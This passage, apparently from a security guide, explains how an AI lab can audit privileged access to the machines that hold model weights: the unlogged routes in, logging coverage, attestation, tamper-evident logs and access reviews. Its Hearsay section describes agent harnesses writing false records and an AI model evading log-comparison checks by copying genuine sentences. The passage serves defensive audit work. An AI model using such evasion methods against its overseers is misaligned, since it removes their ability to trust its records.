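By default, AWS logs when someone creates a snapshot, but not when someone reads its contents. Creating, copying and sharing a snapshot are *management events*, which CloudTrail records automatically. Reading its blocks directly is a *data event*. AWS (2021) added the option to log these reads in July 2021, but AWS's *Logging data events* says that data events remain off by default and cost extra. The volume of entries helps explain why. In AWS's example, a block is 524,288 bytes, so reading a full one-terabyte disk would take about 1.9 million requests, each with its own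 entry.

If the lab shares a snapshot with another AWS account and someone there reads it, AWS doesn't send the data event to the lab. The lab would have a record of the sharing but not of the reading, so it should raise an alarm when anyone shares a snapshot.

According to AWS, the history it provides by default covers 90 days of management events in one region. An auditor who starts on 1 July would find nothing from March in it. To keep older entries, the lab has to set up longer storage in advance.

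### Pipelines, management controllers and the host

A *deployment pipeline* is a chain of programs that installs approved code on production machines. An engineer who changes that code can affect every inference machine without logging in to any of them. The code repository's history shows who wrote and approved each change, and the pipeline's log shows what it installed and where. The repository and pipeline tools normally keep these records by default, and the lab or its software suppliers hold them. The auditor has to match the software version on a machine to a pipeline run, and that run to an approved change. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions automated review of infrastructure code before it joins the shared codebase, which adds a check where this kind of access begins.

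An engineer can also get into a machine without leaving an SSH record by changing its settings. Google's serial console guide includes a startup script that creates an account with administrator powers when the machine next boots. The engineer adds the script from outside the machine, so the auditor needs the history of the machine's settings as well as its login records.

Physical servers usually have a *baseboard management controller*, a small separate computer on the main board. Staff can use it to restart the server, view its screen or install an operating system remotely, even when the server is switched off. Cloud providers don't give this access to customers who rent VMs, but a lab with its own servers has it. The controller normally keeps its own small event log, which the server's owner must copy elsewhere to preserve. In 2023 guidance, the US agencies NSA and CISA warned that security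 software on the server is ineffective against a compromised controller.

In a conventional design, the administrators of the host and its hypervisor may be able to copy a VM's memory or disk. The cloud provider holds the host's logs, and customers don't normally see them. Google's Access Transparency logs Google staff's access to customer content, but customers have to turn it on and Google writes the entries. An audit of the lab may not cover the provider at all.

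These routes require different defences and different logs. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) lists cloud infrastructure compromise and physical attacks separately from attacks on employees' devices.

### A coverage table

The table lists each route and the logs that could record it. "Lab" in the last column means the lab's own systems and cloud accounts, which people like Jonas may administer.

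| Route | SSH log on the VM | Other records on the VM | Control plane log | Log specific to the route | Who holds the main record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSH login | Yes | Kernel events, if rules exist | No | Gateway log | Lab |
| Serial console | No | Console logins and `sudo` | Yes on AWS and Google | Boot diagnostics on Azure | Lab |
| Provider's command agent | No | Script files or kernel events | Yes, perhaps without the command | 30-day command history on AWS | Lab |
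| Container shell | No | Kernel events, if rules exist | No | Cluster audit log, off by default on AWS | Lab |
| Creating a snapshot | No | No | Yes | None | Lab |
| Reading a snapshot | No | No | Only if data events are on | None | The account that reads it |
| Deployment pipeline | Only if it uses SSH | Installation records | Only for changes to the VM itself | Code history and pipeline log | Lab or its suppliers |
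| Management controller | No | At most a restart | No | Controller's event log | Owner of the server |
| Host | No | No | No | Host logs | Provider |

A lab that wants to improve its coverage with little effort should start with the control plane log, which records several of these routes by default. The lab mainly has to keep the log for long enough and store it where Jonas can't edit it.

### How many machines should be sending logs?

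The table lists routes into one machine, but the lab's claim applies to all its inference machines. To calculate coverage, the lab divides the number of machines that send logs by the number that should. The second number is often harder to establish.

On 31 March, the cloud provider's bill lists 2,100 machines, and 1,940 of them (92%) send SSH logs to the lab's central system. Coverage appears to be 97% when measured against the lab's inventory, which lists only 2,000 machines because the lab hasn't yet added a cluster of 100 that it acquired on 15 March. Another 60 machines are on the inventory but send no logs.

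This calculation is correct only if all 1,940 machines sending logs are on the inventory. If 40 of them belonged to the new cluster, only 1,900 of the 2,000 listed machines would be sending logs, and coverage would be 95%. Comparing totals wouldn't show this, so the lab has to match the lists machine by machine.

The bill isn't a complete list either. Suppose the lab also rents 400 machines from a second provider, and in March it created 5,000 extra machines that each lasted an hour to handle busy periods. None of these machines sent logs.

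| Machines counted | Total | Share that sent logs |
|---|---|---|
| On the lab's inventory | 2,000 | 97% |
| On the first provider's bill | 2,100 | 92% |
| With the second provider's machines | 2,500 | 78% |
| With the short-lived machines | 7,500 | 26% |

The last figure changes greatly if the lab counts hours instead of machines. The 5,000 short-lived machines ran for 5,000 hours in total, while the other 2,500 ran for 1.86 million hours if they were on all month, so coverage by machine-hours is still about 77%. Both measures are valid, but the lab should report both because someone could copy the weights from a machine that exists for only an hour.

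An auditor can reconstruct a list of short-lived machines from the control plane log, which records requests to create and delete them. The auditor can then check this list against the cloud provider's bill, since the provider has a financial reason to include everything. Neither source covers servers that the lab owns, so for those the auditor needs purchase records or a count in the data centre.

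Newly acquired clusters also show why an audit should record which dates the logs cover. If the lab had connected its new cluster to the logging system on 25 March, a check on 31 March would have found all 100 machines sending logs, but the first ten days of logs would still be missing. This is a practical problem for fast-growing labs. Anthropic reports that by April 2026 it was adding infrastructure so quickly that its security work had to grow too, and that it retired old infrastructure configurations as part of its response.

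A lab that uses several cloud providers may turn on the same logs everywhere and still have the serial console enabled on Azure and disabled on AWS, because the defaults differ. Each route therefore needs its own coverage percentage. If the audit log is off in clusters containing 600 of the 2,100 machines on the bill, coverage of container shells can't exceed 71%, even if every machine sends SSH logs. These percentages don't measure how many sessions the lab missed, since people may use the unlogged machines more or less than the others.

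### Emergency access

Labs also need a way in when the normal one fails. If the identity provider is down, engineers can't get the certificates they need to repair machines over SSH. Companies therefore keep emergency credentials, often called *break-glass* accounts after the glass over a fire alarm. These have to work without the usual systems, so they may bypass the gateway, the approval process and the central log all at once.

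Microsoft recommends the serial console mainly for when SSH isn't available. An engineer who uses it with a shared root password leaves little evidence of who they are. It is better to store the password in a vault that requires two people to open it, send an alert outside the affected systems when they do, and change the password afterwards. The auditor can then compare vault openings with incident reports and password changes. An opening without an incident needs an explanation, as does a repair made while every normal route was down and the vault stayed shut.

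The lab should also test these credentials on a planned date to check whether they work and whether their use produces the expected records. If the lab's claim for March excludes emergency access, the lab should state how many times people used that access.

### Removing routes instead of logging them

A lab can close a route instead of logging it. It can disable the serial console across its organisation, leave the command agent out of its machines and even remove the SSH server. This can be stronger than logging, because a missing log entry doesn't matter if nobody could have connected. But the auditor then needs evidence that the route was closed throughout March. Settings, like permissions, can change between two checks, so the auditor has to check their history.

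The lab can't remove the host, but some providers have tried to remove people's access to it. AWS's Nitro System, which underlies its current VMs, moves much of the work of a traditional hypervisor onto separate cards with their own processors. AWS says its hosts have no mechanism for staff to log in or read customers' memory. Operators instead use a limited set of authenticated, logged administrative commands, none of which gives access to customer content.

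NCC Group, a security company, reviewed these claims at AWS's request and published its report in 2023. It examined the architecture, including whether staff could log in to hosts, whether administrative commands could reach customer content, and whether hosts ran only signed software from an authorised deployment service. It found no gaps in the design that would undermine the claims. This is good evidence about the design, but a 2023 architecture review can't show what every host was running in March 2026. Customers still have to trust AWS to build its hardware as described and to control which software it signs.

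Nitro also doesn't change the access that the lab's own staff have. Jonas can still create snapshots and send commands through the agent, because AWS offers those features to its customers. The design addresses the last row of the coverage table and does little about the others.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, goes further by denying access even to the company that runs the service. The service handles AI requests that are too demanding for a user's device. Apple says its servers have no remote shell and give staff no privileged access, even during an outage. Only predefined logs and measurements can leave a server.

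Apple publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each server software release in a public log that it can add to but not rewrite. Each server proves which release it is running, and the user's device encrypts a request only for servers whose release is in the log. To add a remote shell, Apple would have to publish the release containing it before users' devices would send requests to servers running it.

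Apple lets outside researchers inspect these releases. In October 2024 it provided a security guide, source code for some components and a way to run the server software in a virtual machine on a Mac. Researchers can use these to look for a hidden login route, but not to inspect the physical servers. Apple says it takes detailed images of components before sealing each server, then checks the servers again at the data centre while an outside observer monitors the process. Users have to trust that process and the way Apple issues the keys that identify genuine servers.

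### Hardware attestation

*Confidential computing* allows a similar approach on rented machines. The processor encrypts a VM's memory with a key that the host's administrators can't obtain, so any copy they make is unreadable. AMD and Intel sell server processors with this feature, and Nvidia offers a version for the graphics processors that run AI models.

The lab also needs to know that its software is running on such a processor. This is the purpose of hardware attestation, which could work as follows on `infer-07`:

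1. When the VM starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of its initial software.
2. The lab's key server sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
3. The processor signs the number and the fingerprint with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
4. The key server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved release.
5. If both are correct, it sends the key that decrypts the weights.

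A lab can close several of these routes by encrypting the model weights and having a key server give the key only to unaltered machines running an approved software release. The lab could approve only a release with no SSH server, command agent or console login. A snapshot of the disk would contain the weights only in encrypted form, and an altered machine wouldn't receive the key. The key server's log would record which machines received the key and which release each was running.

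Attestation identifies a machine's software without establishing that it is secure. If the approved release includes an SSH server, Hanna can log in to a machine that passes attestation. The fingerprint also describes the software only as it was at startup, so someone could get in later through a security flaw in a program. Auditors therefore have to examine what the release contains, and preferably rebuild it from source code to confirm that the fingerprint matches.

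Software updates transfer much of the remaining power to the people who approve releases, because someone who can approve a new version's fingerprint can approve a version with a hidden login. The lab would need a record of those approvals at least as good as its old record of logins, and the "twelve approved engineers" who matter might be the ones who can sign a release.

Confidential VMs also require trust in the processor's own firmware. In 2025, Google researchers disclosed a flaw in the way AMD processors checked updates to their microcode, the low-level instructions that control a processor. A host administrator could use the flaw to load malicious microcode and defeat the VMs' protection. AMD issued a fix, and attestation can show which microcode version a machine reports. The key server has to reject versions with known flaws, so someone at the lab has to keep its list up to date.

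Removing every route into a machine suits inference machines better than research clusters, because inference machines run the same software for long periods and engineers can replace a faulty one instead of logging in to repair it. Researchers investigating a new model often need to inspect a running program, and removing every route will slow that work. If the lab builds a special debugging release, it has recreated privileged access and has to log each use of that release.

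Physical access remains the weakest point. TEE.fail, an academic paper published in 2025, showed that an attacker could forge attestations. It describes extracting secret keys from Intel and AMD systems with a device costing less than $1,000, placed between a server's processor and its memory. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside the scope of their protections, so a lab that relies on attestation still needs locked rooms, tamper checks and records of who entered the data centre. If the lab rents its machines, the provider keeps those records.

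## Can the audit log itself be trusted?

When Hanna logs in to `infer-07`, the machine records her login in a file on its own disk. She then uses `sudo` to act as root, and as root she could delete the entry or change the name in it to a colleague's. An auditor who reads the file months later therefore depends on the honesty of the people whose access it records.

A lab can reduce this dependence by immediately sending entries to another system, storing them where nobody can overwrite them, putting different people in charge of the storage, and adding cryptographic checks that reveal changes.

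### Moving entries out of an administrator's reach

The simplest defence is for `infer-07` to send each new entry immediately to a central log server. If Hanna deletes the local copy, the central copy remains, and an auditor who compares the two will see the difference. She can still stop the program that sends the entries, but by then the records of her login and her `sudo` command have left the machine.

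Storing log entries quickly matters more against an intruder who breaks into root. Linux's standard audit system queues entries before storing them, and researchers showed in 2020 that an intruder can alter the queue before the entries about the break-in leave it. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib et al., 2025) calls the delay between an event and its logging the "tamper window". A machine could close this window by pausing until each entry is safe, but the pauses slow it down. HardLog, a research system, pauses only for selected critical operations, until their entries reach a small separate computer.

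The central log server has administrators too, so the lab can keep the entries in write-once storage, where files can't be changed or deleted before a set date. AWS's storage service has one mode in which users with a special permission can remove the lock early, and a stricter one in which even the account's root user can't. Even in the stricter mode, someone can destroy the files by closing the account. An auditor should ask which mode the lab used and when the lock took effect, because a lock set in April doesn't protect March's entries from changes made in March. Write-once storage also doesn't check whether an entry is true when it is saved.

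If production administrators also manage the log server's cloud account, they can shorten the retention period or redirect new entries. The lab should therefore keep the log server in a separate account run by people with no production access. The auditor also has to check who can reset passwords or grant roles in both accounts, since that person can bypass the separation. People on both sides could still agree to hide a login, and a small lab may not have enough staff to separate the roles at all.

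### Hash chains and outside checkpoints

With all these defences in place, the auditor still has to trust whoever runs the log server. Cryptographic checks can reduce that trust. Most of them use a *hash function*, H, which turns any input into a short code of fixed length. The same input always gives the same code, and for a good function, such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same code. In a *hash chain*, the system computes a code for each entry from that entry and the previous code:

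h(i) = H(h(i−1) || entry(i))

The symbol || means that the system joins the two pieces end to end. Each code therefore depends on every entry before it.

A toy version uses ordinary arithmetic instead of a real hash function. Each entry is a number. Multiplying the previous code by 7, adding the entry and keeping the last two digits gives the next code. The starting code is 10. Suppose entry 2 is 61, which stands for a login by someone who isn't one of the twelve, and an administrator changes it to 62, which stands for a login by Hanna.

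| Entry | Original number | Original code | Changed number | New code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 95 | 25 | 95 |
| 2 | 61 | 26 | 62 | 27 |
| 3 | 08 | 90 | 08 | 97 |
| 4 | 40 | 70 | 40 | 19 |

The original code for entry 2 comes from 7 × 95 + 61 = 726. If the administrator changes the entry but leaves the codes alone, the auditor will calculate 27 where the log has 26. But the administrator can do the same arithmetic and replace that code and all the later ones. The new chain is consistent, and nothing in it shows that the last code used to be 70. Deleting entry 4 is even easier, because the first three entries already form a valid chain.

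A careful forger can be caught only if someone else holds an old code. The lab can regularly send a copy of the latest code, called a *checkpoint*, to its auditor, a customer or a public timestamping service. Once the auditor has received 70 for entry 4, the lab can't present a chain in which entry 4 has the code 19. A SHA-256 code is 32 bytes, so hourly checkpoints for all of March would take about 24 kilobytes. Checkpoints also don't disclose the entries.

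An administrator can still rewrite entries made since the last checkpoint, so hourly checkpoints leave up to an hour of entries open to change. A dishonest lab could also keep two versions of its log and send different checkpoints to different outsiders, who would notice only if they compared checkpoints. Zhao tells buyers who see the words "tamper-proof logs" to ask which record the audited party doesn't write. Zhao says the evidence can't establish that a log is tamper-proof, even when the signatures and an outside checkpoint verify.

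### Merkle trees

To check one entry against a checkpoint in a hash chain, the auditor needs the entries between them. That is easy with 497 logins, but a lab that records every file its machines open could have billions of entries, many of them private. A *Merkle tree* lets the auditor check one entry without reading the others. The system combines the entries' codes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one code remains. This top code is called the root and is unrelated to the root account.

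With the same four entries and the same arithmetic, 25 and 61 give 36 (7 × 25 + 61 = 236), 08 and 40 give 96, and 36 and 96 give 48:

```
          48
        /    \
      36      96
     /  \    /  \
   25    61 08   40
```

The lab gives 48 to the auditor as a checkpoint. Later, to prove that entry 3 is in the log, it sends the auditor 08 along with the neighbouring codes, 40 and 36. The auditor combines 08 with 40 to get 96, then 36 with 96 to get 48, which matches the checkpoint. The neighbouring codes form an *inclusion proof*. A real tree has a hash of each entry at the bottom, so the proof doesn't include the text of other entries. The proof also stays short, because each extra code doubles the number of entries the tree can hold. A log of 497 entries needs nine codes, and a log of a billion needs 30.

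A similar proof can show that the lab has only added entries since an earlier checkpoint. Public logs of website certificates use both kinds of proof.

An auditor with a record of one connection from the gateway could use an inclusion proof to check that the server's log contains it. But the lab can't use inclusion proofs to show that nobody outside the twelve connected, because each proof covers an entry the lab has chosen to present. The auditor has to read the whole log to check that nobody else connected.

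### Keys that the machine replaces after each use

Anyone can recalculate a hash chain because it involves no secret. In another method, the machine uses a secret key to calculate a *tag* for each entry. Nobody can produce a valid tag without the key, but an intruder with root can read the key from memory. The machine therefore calculates a new key after every entry and erases the old one. The calculation works in only one direction, so an intruder who finds key 401 can't work out key 400 or forge entry 400. The auditor holds the starting secret and can calculate every key.

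Nitro, the system that Zhao and colleagues built, works this way. It combines the tags into a single running tag with an operation called XOR, which gives 1 where two binary digits differ and 0 where they match. If three entries have the tags 0110, 1011 and 0001, the running tag goes from 0110 to 1101 to 1100. (Nitro's real tags have 64 digits.)

An intruder who gets root after the third entry finds the running tag 1100 in memory. To delete entry 3, the intruder has to change the running tag back to 1101, which requires the tag for entry 3, and the machine has erased the key that made it. If the machine had saved each running tag beside the log in readable form, the intruder could delete the entry and restore the old tag. This *truncation attack* works against an earlier system, KennyLoggings. Nitro saves a running tag occasionally, but first combines it with a one-time secret that it then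 erases. With the secret 1010, for example, it would save 1101 as 0111. The auditor can recalculate these secrets, find the last saved tag that matches the log, and rely on the entries up to that point.

The guarantee ends when the intruder gets root, because they then have the current key and can sign false entries. This is a serious limitation for audits of privileged access, because the people being audited have root legitimately. Hanna couldn't alter the record of her login at 14:02 or of her `sudo` command without detection. But she copied the weights as root at 14:11, so the guarantee doesn't cover the record of the copying. The method also can't stop Hanna from erasing the whole log, so the lab still needs a copy elsewhere.

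The auditor could forge the log too, since the starting secret is enough to make valid tags for any set of entries. A customer who relies on this method has to trust the auditor not to.

| What a person with root does | Hash chain alone | Hash chain or Merkle tree with outside checkpoints | Replaced keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes an old entry and recalculates the codes | Not detected | Detected if a checkpoint covers the entry | Detected if the entry predates their root access |
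| Deletes the latest entries | Not detected | Detected if a checkpoint covers them | Detected if they predate root access and saved tags are secret |
| Makes the machine write a false entry | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |
| Stops the machine from recording an event | Not detected | Not detected | Not detected |

### What protection costs on a busy machine

Nitro calculates each tag inside the kernel as the event happens, before the entry waits in any queue. This leaves an intruder almost no time to interfere, but it adds work to every recorded event. To limit this work, Nitro gives each processor core its own key, so the cores don't have to wait for one another, and it keeps entries compact. They averaged 24 bytes in a simulation of a mail server, compared with 850 bytes for Linux's standard audit program. Signed entries can also stay in memory longer, so the machine moves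 them to disk in larger batches.

Zhao and colleagues tested Nitro on virtual machines with 36 logical cores, using seven heavy workloads and repeating each experiment 30 times. They measured how much log data each system lost.

| System | Cryptographic protection | Log data lost, by workload |
|---|---|---|
| QuickLog2 | Yes | 31% to 98% |
| eAudit with Nitro's cryptography added | Yes | 10% to 52% |
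| eAudit | No | 0% to 5% |
| Nitro | Yes | 0% to 2.2% |

QuickLog2, the best earlier system of this type, also increased processor time by 16% to 895%. Nitro's overhead was 10 to 25 times lower on the heavy workloads and 2 to 10 times lower on everyday programs such as a web browser. Adding Nitro's cryptography to eAudit, a fast logger without protection, multiplied eAudit's overhead by about 5.8 and its losses by about 35. Nitro's advantage therefore comes largely from how it handles entries before and after signing them.

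The team chose these workloads to overload the logger, and a few hundred SSH logins a month would never come close to doing so. The losses matter for a lab that records every file access, particularly since someone could deliberately create a heavy load to hide one operation among thousands. Lost events can also confuse the auditor. The remaining log still verifies if the system drops an event before signing it, but verification fails if the system drops it after signing, which makes an overloaded machine look like one that somebody has tampered with.

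A variant called Nitro-R reduces the load by discarding repeated events. With its usual setting, if the same program makes the same request twice within a second, the log keeps only one entry. This removed 88% of redundant entries in the heavy tests, but an auditor could not count how often a program read from a file. Zhao and colleagues recommend the original version where log integrity matters most.

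Nitro was also tested against two staged attacks, including one that gained root access and then deleted a random number of the latest log entries. Nitro detected the changes in all 20 runs of each attack and identified the entries that were still intact. The test slightly favored Nitro because it saved a secret tag for every entry, while in normal use it saves one only occasionally.

### A log that is false from the start

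Cryptography protects a log entry only after it is written, so it can't help if the program that writes the log leaves out events or records false ones. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with AI agents. A program called a *harness* runs each agent, passes messages between it and the model, and writes the record of what happened. The team added a hash chain to the record of aider, a coding harness, then made the harness leave out a reply from the model in 14 runs and, in another 14, add a sentence the model had never produced.

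The hash chain verified in all 28 runs even though the record was false, because the harness calculated the codes from whatever it wrote. The team found all 28 falsehoods by comparing the harness's log, in both directions, with a second log kept outside the harness. Fourteen replies were missing from the harness's log, and 14 sentences appeared only there. Zhao cites this result alongside a proof that an intact log need not be complete.

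The harness couldn't avoid exchanging traffic with the model, starting programs or changing files, and the outside log recorded all three. In later runs, the harness could reach the network only through the program that recorded the traffic, and it had no permission to write to the outside log.

The 28 runs were an easy test, since the team knew what was false. In a harder one, Dai and colleagues fixed their comparison rules before making 84 new records, then altered copies of 66 of them. The comparison found 64 of the alterations. It raised no false alarms on the 84 originals, but it found real omissions in 15. The omissions came from SWE-agent, a widely used harness that, without any tampering, rejects some of the model's replies and records neither the reply nor the rejection.

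Reading the record more carefully is a poor substitute for a second log. The most reliable AI reader noticed about half of the alterations in a set of 115 altered records and wrongly flagged 5% of the unaltered records. Human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 10% of the unaltered records.

The team also gave an AI model the comparison rules and asked it to add false passages that would escape them. It failed in all 65 attempts with new text but succeeded in all 35 that copied a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record, because the rules checked only whether a sentence appeared somewhere in the outside log. After a one-line change that let each outside entry match only one sentence, all 50 attempts in a second round failed. An auditor of SSH logs should likewise match each connection at the gateway to no more than one login on the server,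 because a copied entry could otherwise look genuine.

The study covered five harnesses, tasks of up to seven minutes and a single operator, so its detection rates may not carry over to SSH logs. But the reason the hash chain failed applies to any log. If someone with root on `infer-07` alters the SSH server so that it doesn't record logins with one key, a hash chain over its log will still verify. The gateway's record could reveal the missing logins, if the same person can't alter it too. To guard against a dishonest operator, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of 708 calls and found that all of them matched their outside log.

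### Records that disappear by accident

Many gaps in logs are accidental. In September 2024, Microsoft lost security logs that its cloud customers used to look for intruders. According to the company's review, quoted in Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, a fix for a bug in the log collection service triggered another bug in the monitoring agents that upload log data, causing some of them to malfunction from 2 September.

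Microsoft noticed the fault on 5 September. As a temporary workaround, it periodically restarted the agents or their servers, according to Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services*. Microsoft told customers that the fault lasted from 2 to 19 September, in a notice first reported by Business Insider, but CISO2CISO reports that some services had problems until 3 October. Microsoft said the fault was unrelated to any security compromise.

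The services kept running, so customers had little reason to suspect a problem. Heimdal Security lists sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, among those that may be incomplete. If the fictional lab had used Entra, an auditor checking that September might have found SSH certificates with no matching sign-in. The auditor could have suspected forgery when the sign-in records were actually missing because of a fault at Microsoft.

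Collectors can also stop when the storage behind them fills up. On 25 July 2024, the log store of a cloud platform at the UK's Ministry of Justice (2024) ran out of disk space, and the collectors began giving errors because they couldn't add entries to their queues. Restarting them helped for only a few minutes. Staff then increased the disk space by half, and about an hour after the first errors the collectors were processing logs again. While investigating the cause, staff temporarily stopped the collectors from sending logs to that store, which created another gap.

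Some missing entries are only late. During an incident in October 2025, Datadog's *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025) warned customers that searches might look incomplete until Datadog finished adding delayed records. An auditor who exported a log before then could have received fewer entries than one who waited, so an export should include its creation time and whether any data was still arriving.

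A lab can detect many of these gaps by numbering its entries. If the central server receives entries 411, 412 and 415 from a machine, two are missing. Each machine can also send a "still running" message, or *heartbeat*, every minute. That makes 44,640 messages in March, so a machine that sent only 44,600 was silent for about 40 minutes, and the lab has to find out why. Heartbeats alone might not have revealed Microsoft's fault, in which some data still arrived. They also don't help if someone with root stops the login entries and leaves the heartbeat running.

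If a server's clock is wrong, its log entries exist but have the wrong times. If the clock on `infer-07` is five minutes fast, a login at 23:58 on 31 March appears in the log as 00:03 on 1 April, outside the period the lab's claim covers. An auditor who allows only a minute's difference between logs will also fail to match this entry to the gateway's. The server uses the same clock to check whether a certificate has expired, so a server whose clock is a day slow will accept certificates that expired hours ago.

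A hash chain records the order of entries in a log, but it doesn't correct wrong timestamps. The central server can help by adding its own arrival time to each entry. A steady five-minute difference between the two times suggests a wrong clock, while a sudden one might mean the network failed or someone with root changed the time.

### Records that nobody kept

The US Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes an investigation that lacked crucial logs because they had never been created. In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to China read email at 22 organisations, including the US State and Commerce departments. The group had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016 to sign login tokens, and used it to forge tokens that Microsoft's email service accepted.

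The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert called "Big Yellow Taxi", which its staff had built to detect unusual activity in a log of access to individual mailboxes. The log came with a premium licence that few, if any, of the other victims had bought. The Board heard that few organisations analysed this log in detail, so many customers might have missed the intrusion even with the log switched on.

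After the discovery, Microsoft turned on the extra logging for other victims, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft hadn't collected a full history of earlier activity, so it couldn't give one to the Commerce Department. It first gave 21 June as the date the intruders accessed Commerce's data, but logs it provided later showed access on 6 June. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had trouble checking Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the British victims didn't have the extra logs either.

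The standard practice was to keep logs for only 30 days, which made the start of the intrusion uncertain. Microsoft dated it to 15 May, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it might have begun earlier.

The theft of the key was harder still to investigate. Microsoft considered 46 hypotheses, and in September 2023 it said that the group had probably found the key in a file saved after a system crash. It later realised that it had no evidence of such a file containing the key, but didn't publish a correction until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key, and it had no logs that could settle the question.

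The Board recommended that cloud providers log all access to customers' business data, including their own access, and keep these logs for at least six months at no extra charge. An auditor who asks in July for records from March would find them in such logs, but not in AWS's default history.

The Board recommended much longer retention for systems that hold signing keys. Providers should keep access logs for as long as a key is in use and for at least two years after it expires, and should keep some especially valuable logs for ten years or more. The fictional lab's certificate authority holds a signing key. If the lab created that key in 2022 and retires it in 2027, it would have to keep its 2022 access logs until at least 2029.

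## What do access reviews show about who could have connected?

If the logs for part of March are missing, an auditor can still ask who was able to connect. If the lab could show that only twelve engineers had permission at any time that month, the gap would matter less, because anyone else would have had to break in. The usual evidence is an access review, but the lists that managers review often leave out people who could connect.

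### A review from start to finish

GitLab, which makes a platform for writing and storing software, publishes the instructions its staff follow. Its *Access Review Procedure* describes the whole review cycle, and its *Runbook for audit evidence gathering procedures* gives the commands for extracting the lists.

1. An engineer exports the accounts and permissions from a system, preferably with the dates when each account was created and last used.
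2. To show that the export is complete, the engineer attaches the query, the number of rows it returned and a screenshot with the clock visible.
3. The compliance team compares the accounts with the personnel system's list of current staff, which reveals people who have left. Managers or system owners review the rest.
4. They record a decision on each account within ten business days. If they miss the deadline, the head of security hears about it and the accounts lose their access.
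5. When a reviewer refuses an account, the employee's manager has seven days to confirm or object. If they can't agree, the access goes. The compliance team requests the removal, but only the system's owner or the IT department can carry it out.
6. Someone exports the list again, or takes a screenshot, to confirm the removal.

GitLab reviews privileged users' access every quarter and most other users' access once a year. The whole cycle has to finish within the quarter, so if an account the reviewer rejected is still active on the last day, the review can be ineffective for compliance purposes. An outside auditor usually checks a sample of finished reviews.

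The second step can reveal accounts lost between the query and the manager's spreadsheet, but not accounts the query missed. If the query returned 212 rows and the spreadsheet has 209, three accounts were lost. If the query covered only one of two clusters, both will have 212 rows and neither will include the second cluster's accounts.

GitLab's engineers also sign the exported files with a key on a hardware token, so that an auditor can tell who signed a file and whether it has changed since. In the runbook's example from March 2022, the exported policy file dates from 11:46 and its signature from 12:08, so the signature can't rule out a change in those 22 minutes. GitLab also asks for a dated record of the commands, which shows how the engineer produced the file. Automatic collection would leave less room for mistakes or edits. GitLab's unfinished page *Access Check (accesschk)* describes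 jobs that automatically collect lists of users, applications and groups.

### Twelve names and a thirteenth person

A permission list shows what the lab has assigned to each account. *Effective permission* is what a person can actually do, including through groups, roles inherited from a higher level of the cloud account, and any power to change permissions.

Suppose the auditor exports the access policy for the cloud project that contains the inference machines. The policy's only line lets the group `inference-admins` log in as administrators. The group's twelve members are the twelve approved engineers. The auditor then looks at the level above the project and finds a second group, which contains a third.

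| Group | Power | Members |
|---|---|---|
| `inference-admins` | Log in to the inference machines | The twelve engineers |
| `platform-oncall` | Change the access policy of any production project | Four of the twelve, and the group `platform-leads` |
| `platform-leads` | None of its own | One of the twelve, and Jonas Reid |

Jonas has no permission to log in. But because `platform-leads` belongs to `platform-oncall`, he can add himself to the project's policy, log in, and then remove himself. If the auditor listed the direct members of the first two groups and left out any entry that wasn't a person, the list would still have twelve names.

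GitLab's commands would find most of this because they include inherited policies and list the members of every group in the policy. The runbook doesn't mention groups inside groups, though, so an engineer who followed it literally might stop at `platform-leads` and miss Jonas's name.

The lab could fairly object that Jonas had no login permission in March. To address this, the auditor can make separate lists of people who could connect and people who could have given themselves that ability, then check the history of policy changes to see whether anyone on the second list did so.

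Anyone who controls the software that configures the machines also belongs on the second list. GitLab configures servers with a tool called Chef, and its runbook collects three lists: people with root access to the Chef server, Chef users, and people with senior rights over the repository that holds Chef's code.

Hanna's manager can judge whether she still needs access, but an automated account, such as the deployment service account, has no manager unless the lab appoints an owner. The owner also has to know who can use the account. If thirty engineers can edit the deployment script, the account's single entry on the access list covers all thirty. For systems under payment card rules, GitLab reviews both service accounts and people's accounts at least every six months.

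### Keys that nobody removed

A cloud policy doesn't cover keys stored on the machines. If Hanna's predecessor left a public key in an account's `authorized_keys` file on `infer-07`, anyone who has the matching private key and can reach the machine over the network can still log in to that account.

In 2015, Ylonen and colleagues warned that many organisations didn't know how many SSH keys they had or who held copies. Where the network allows direct connections, one added key lets its owner bypass a gateway that records sessions, and the key can go unnoticed for years.

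Tatu Ylonen, who invented SSH, reported in *SSH Key Management Challenges and Requirements* (2019) that about 90% of authorised keys were unused at several large financial institutions where a team had monitored them. About 10% of the keys at the organisations the team worked with gave root or administrator access. Some keys were 10 to 20 years old, and some opened tens of thousands of servers each. *Malware & Hackers Collect SSH Keys to Spread Attack*, a page from Ylonen's company, describes one financial institution with 3 million keys for 15,000 servers, an average of 200 per server. If the 10% figure held there, about 20 of those 200 keys would have given root or administrator access.

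These numbers are old, and Ylonen's company sells software for managing keys. Its customers were mostly large, long-established organisations that may have come to it because they had a problem. A young AI lab that has always used short-lived certificates could have far fewer forgotten keys. But forgotten keys can accumulate at any company, because an unused key causes no visible trouble, while deleting one that a program still needs can stop the program.

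Ylonen and colleagues recommend scanning every account on every server and matching each key to a recorded approval. Any key without one should raise an alert. They also recommend moving key files to places where ordinary users can't change them. Someone with root can still change them, so the lab has to repeat the scans.

Certificates remove the need for these files, but if `infer-07` accepts any suitable certificate from the lab's certificate authority (CA), a scan of the machine won't show who can get one. Ylonen points out that the auditor then has to rely on an audit of the CA. At the fictional lab, this means checking both who can get a certificate under the CA's rules and who can change those rules.

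### Reviewers who approve everything

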